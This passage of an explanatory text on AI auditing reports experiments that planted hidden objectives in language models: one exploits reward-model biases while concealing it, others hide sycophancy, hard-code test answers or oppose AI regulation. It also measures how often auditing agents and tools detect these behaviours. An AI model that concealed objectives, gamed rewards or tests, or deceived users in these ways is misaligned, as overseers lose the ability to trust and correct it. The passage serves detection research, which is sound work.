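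Marks and colleagues then estimated how much the classifier's performance would change if they set each feature to zero. This left 67 features that mattered. For each one, they read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most strongly and judged whether it had anything to do with profession. They rejected 55, including some that responded to words associated with women, and set those to zero. The table shows the results on biographies in which both professions had equal numbers of men and women:

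| Classifier | Matches the profession | Matches the gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Deleted, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining on the original data did not bring the shortcut back, even though gender still predicted every label. People also chose well which features to delete. When the researchers instead used balanced, labelled data to pick the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender, deleting those gave the same accuracy on profession but a lower worst-group accuracy of 62.9%. The method did not work with individual neurons in place of features, because people could interpret hardly any of them.

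This case was favourable because people already know that gender is not part of a profession, and the features were easy to recognise. A person might not recognise the unknown cue in the chest X-rays even when looking at the right feature. The model was also small, with 70 million parameters. Even so, the autoencoders missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in its activity, and inspecting the features would not reveal a shortcut in the part they missed.

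### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A language model can rely on a proxy more general than any one cue. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. They then tested whether other researchers could discover this objective.

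The training began with invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. The model then also exploited the other five, as well as new biases it read about in a news article during a conversation. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not have done this. The researchers also trained it to conceal its objective of exploiting such biases.

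Four teams knew nothing about this training. To succeed, a team had to trace a strange habit, ending poems with verses about the poem itself, to the biases, and to identify more than 90% of them. The times below run until a team discovered that the model knew about the biases:

| Team | Access | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model's internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
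| 2 | model's internals and training data | 11 | 31 | yes |
| 3 | the same, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | only the model's answers | over 14 | over 70 | no |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases and led the researcher to the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts the teams received. Team 3 worked without the model's internals. It wrote the start of the model's answer, using words that suggested a private plan and something the model should not mention. Some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models, which gave the team search terms for the training data.

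The teams' times are a poor measure of what sparse features add. The organisers had planned a single team with autoencoders and split it only after one member had found the answer in 90 minutes, so Team 1's time is that of the fastest person in a larger group. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to that researcher's sentence would also have found the documents. The search used a small separate model and gave no information about the audited one. Sparse features did have an advantage when researchers started from an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it, because the text search usually failed in those cases.

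Team 4's failure also does not show how much looking inside the model helps, because the team had no access to the training data either. All three successful teams found the objective through documents that stated it outright. If a model picked up a preference from thousands of raters' choices, no document would state it.

### Detection rates in 2026

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured success rates on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

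The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many plain-text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on the models with the strongest training against confession. Sparse features helped little overall.

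The training method made a large difference. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations. Most models that learn a proxy from labels, recorded actions or preferences are more like the models trained on demonstrations.

One hidden behaviour was sycophancy, in the form of deferring to users who were wrong. The agent found it in only 17 of 64 runs through ordinary conversation, but in 41 when it had transcripts from a separate tool that had tested the model in long conversations. Another behaviour was writing code that passes tests by hard-coding the expected results. Sparse features pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding instead and missed the behaviour.

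An audit that misses this much gives limited reassurance. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective and an audit never flags a model without one. If the audit detects 58% of hidden objectives, a clean result lowers the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 4.5%. If it detects 22%, the probability falls only to about 8%. The true probabilities could differ, because Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour in every model and so could not measure how often the agent would flag a model without one. Haiku 4.5 is also small by current standards, and a stronger agent might make better use of the same tools.

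Once researchers have found the right features, they can control a planted behaviour very precisely. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes two models with three planted objectives each, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand. Suppressing the relevant features while the models wrote their answers reduced the behaviour from 100% to zero. But the researchers found those features using transcripts in which the objective was already visible, so an auditor who had never seen the behaviour would find them harder to identify.

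Researchers planted all these objectives through narrow extra training, so they may leave clearer traces than a proxy that develops over a whole training run. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. No current method can establish that a model has no hidden objective.

### Cost compared with a behavioural test

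For a known cue, a behavioural test usually takes less work than looking for signs during training or inside the model. McCoy and colleagues needed only templates to generate HANS, and anyone who can get answers from a model can run such a test. The small-network method also needs little computation, but it requires the training data. Once the network has computed the images' features, last-layer retraining takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for 1.2 million images, but it needs balanced examples that could also serve as a behavioural test.

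Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computing, although researchers can reuse it afterwards. People or other models then have to interpret its features. In the biography experiment there were 67 to read, but the main autoencoder that Marks and colleagues analysed after their audit had a million, so an auditor needs a way to choose which features to examine.

The extra effort of looking inside a model is easiest to justify when nobody knows what to test. A researcher who notices that a profession classifier responds to words associated with women can then test it on biographies of male nurses. Some of the agent's successes in *AuditBench* happened this way. In one group of models biased against regulating AI, the agent found the bias through ordinary conversation in one of 16 runs. Sparse features about AI governance led it to ask about specific policies, and it then found the bias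 in eight. It did better with two of the tools that needed no access to the model's internals, finding the bias in 15 runs with each.
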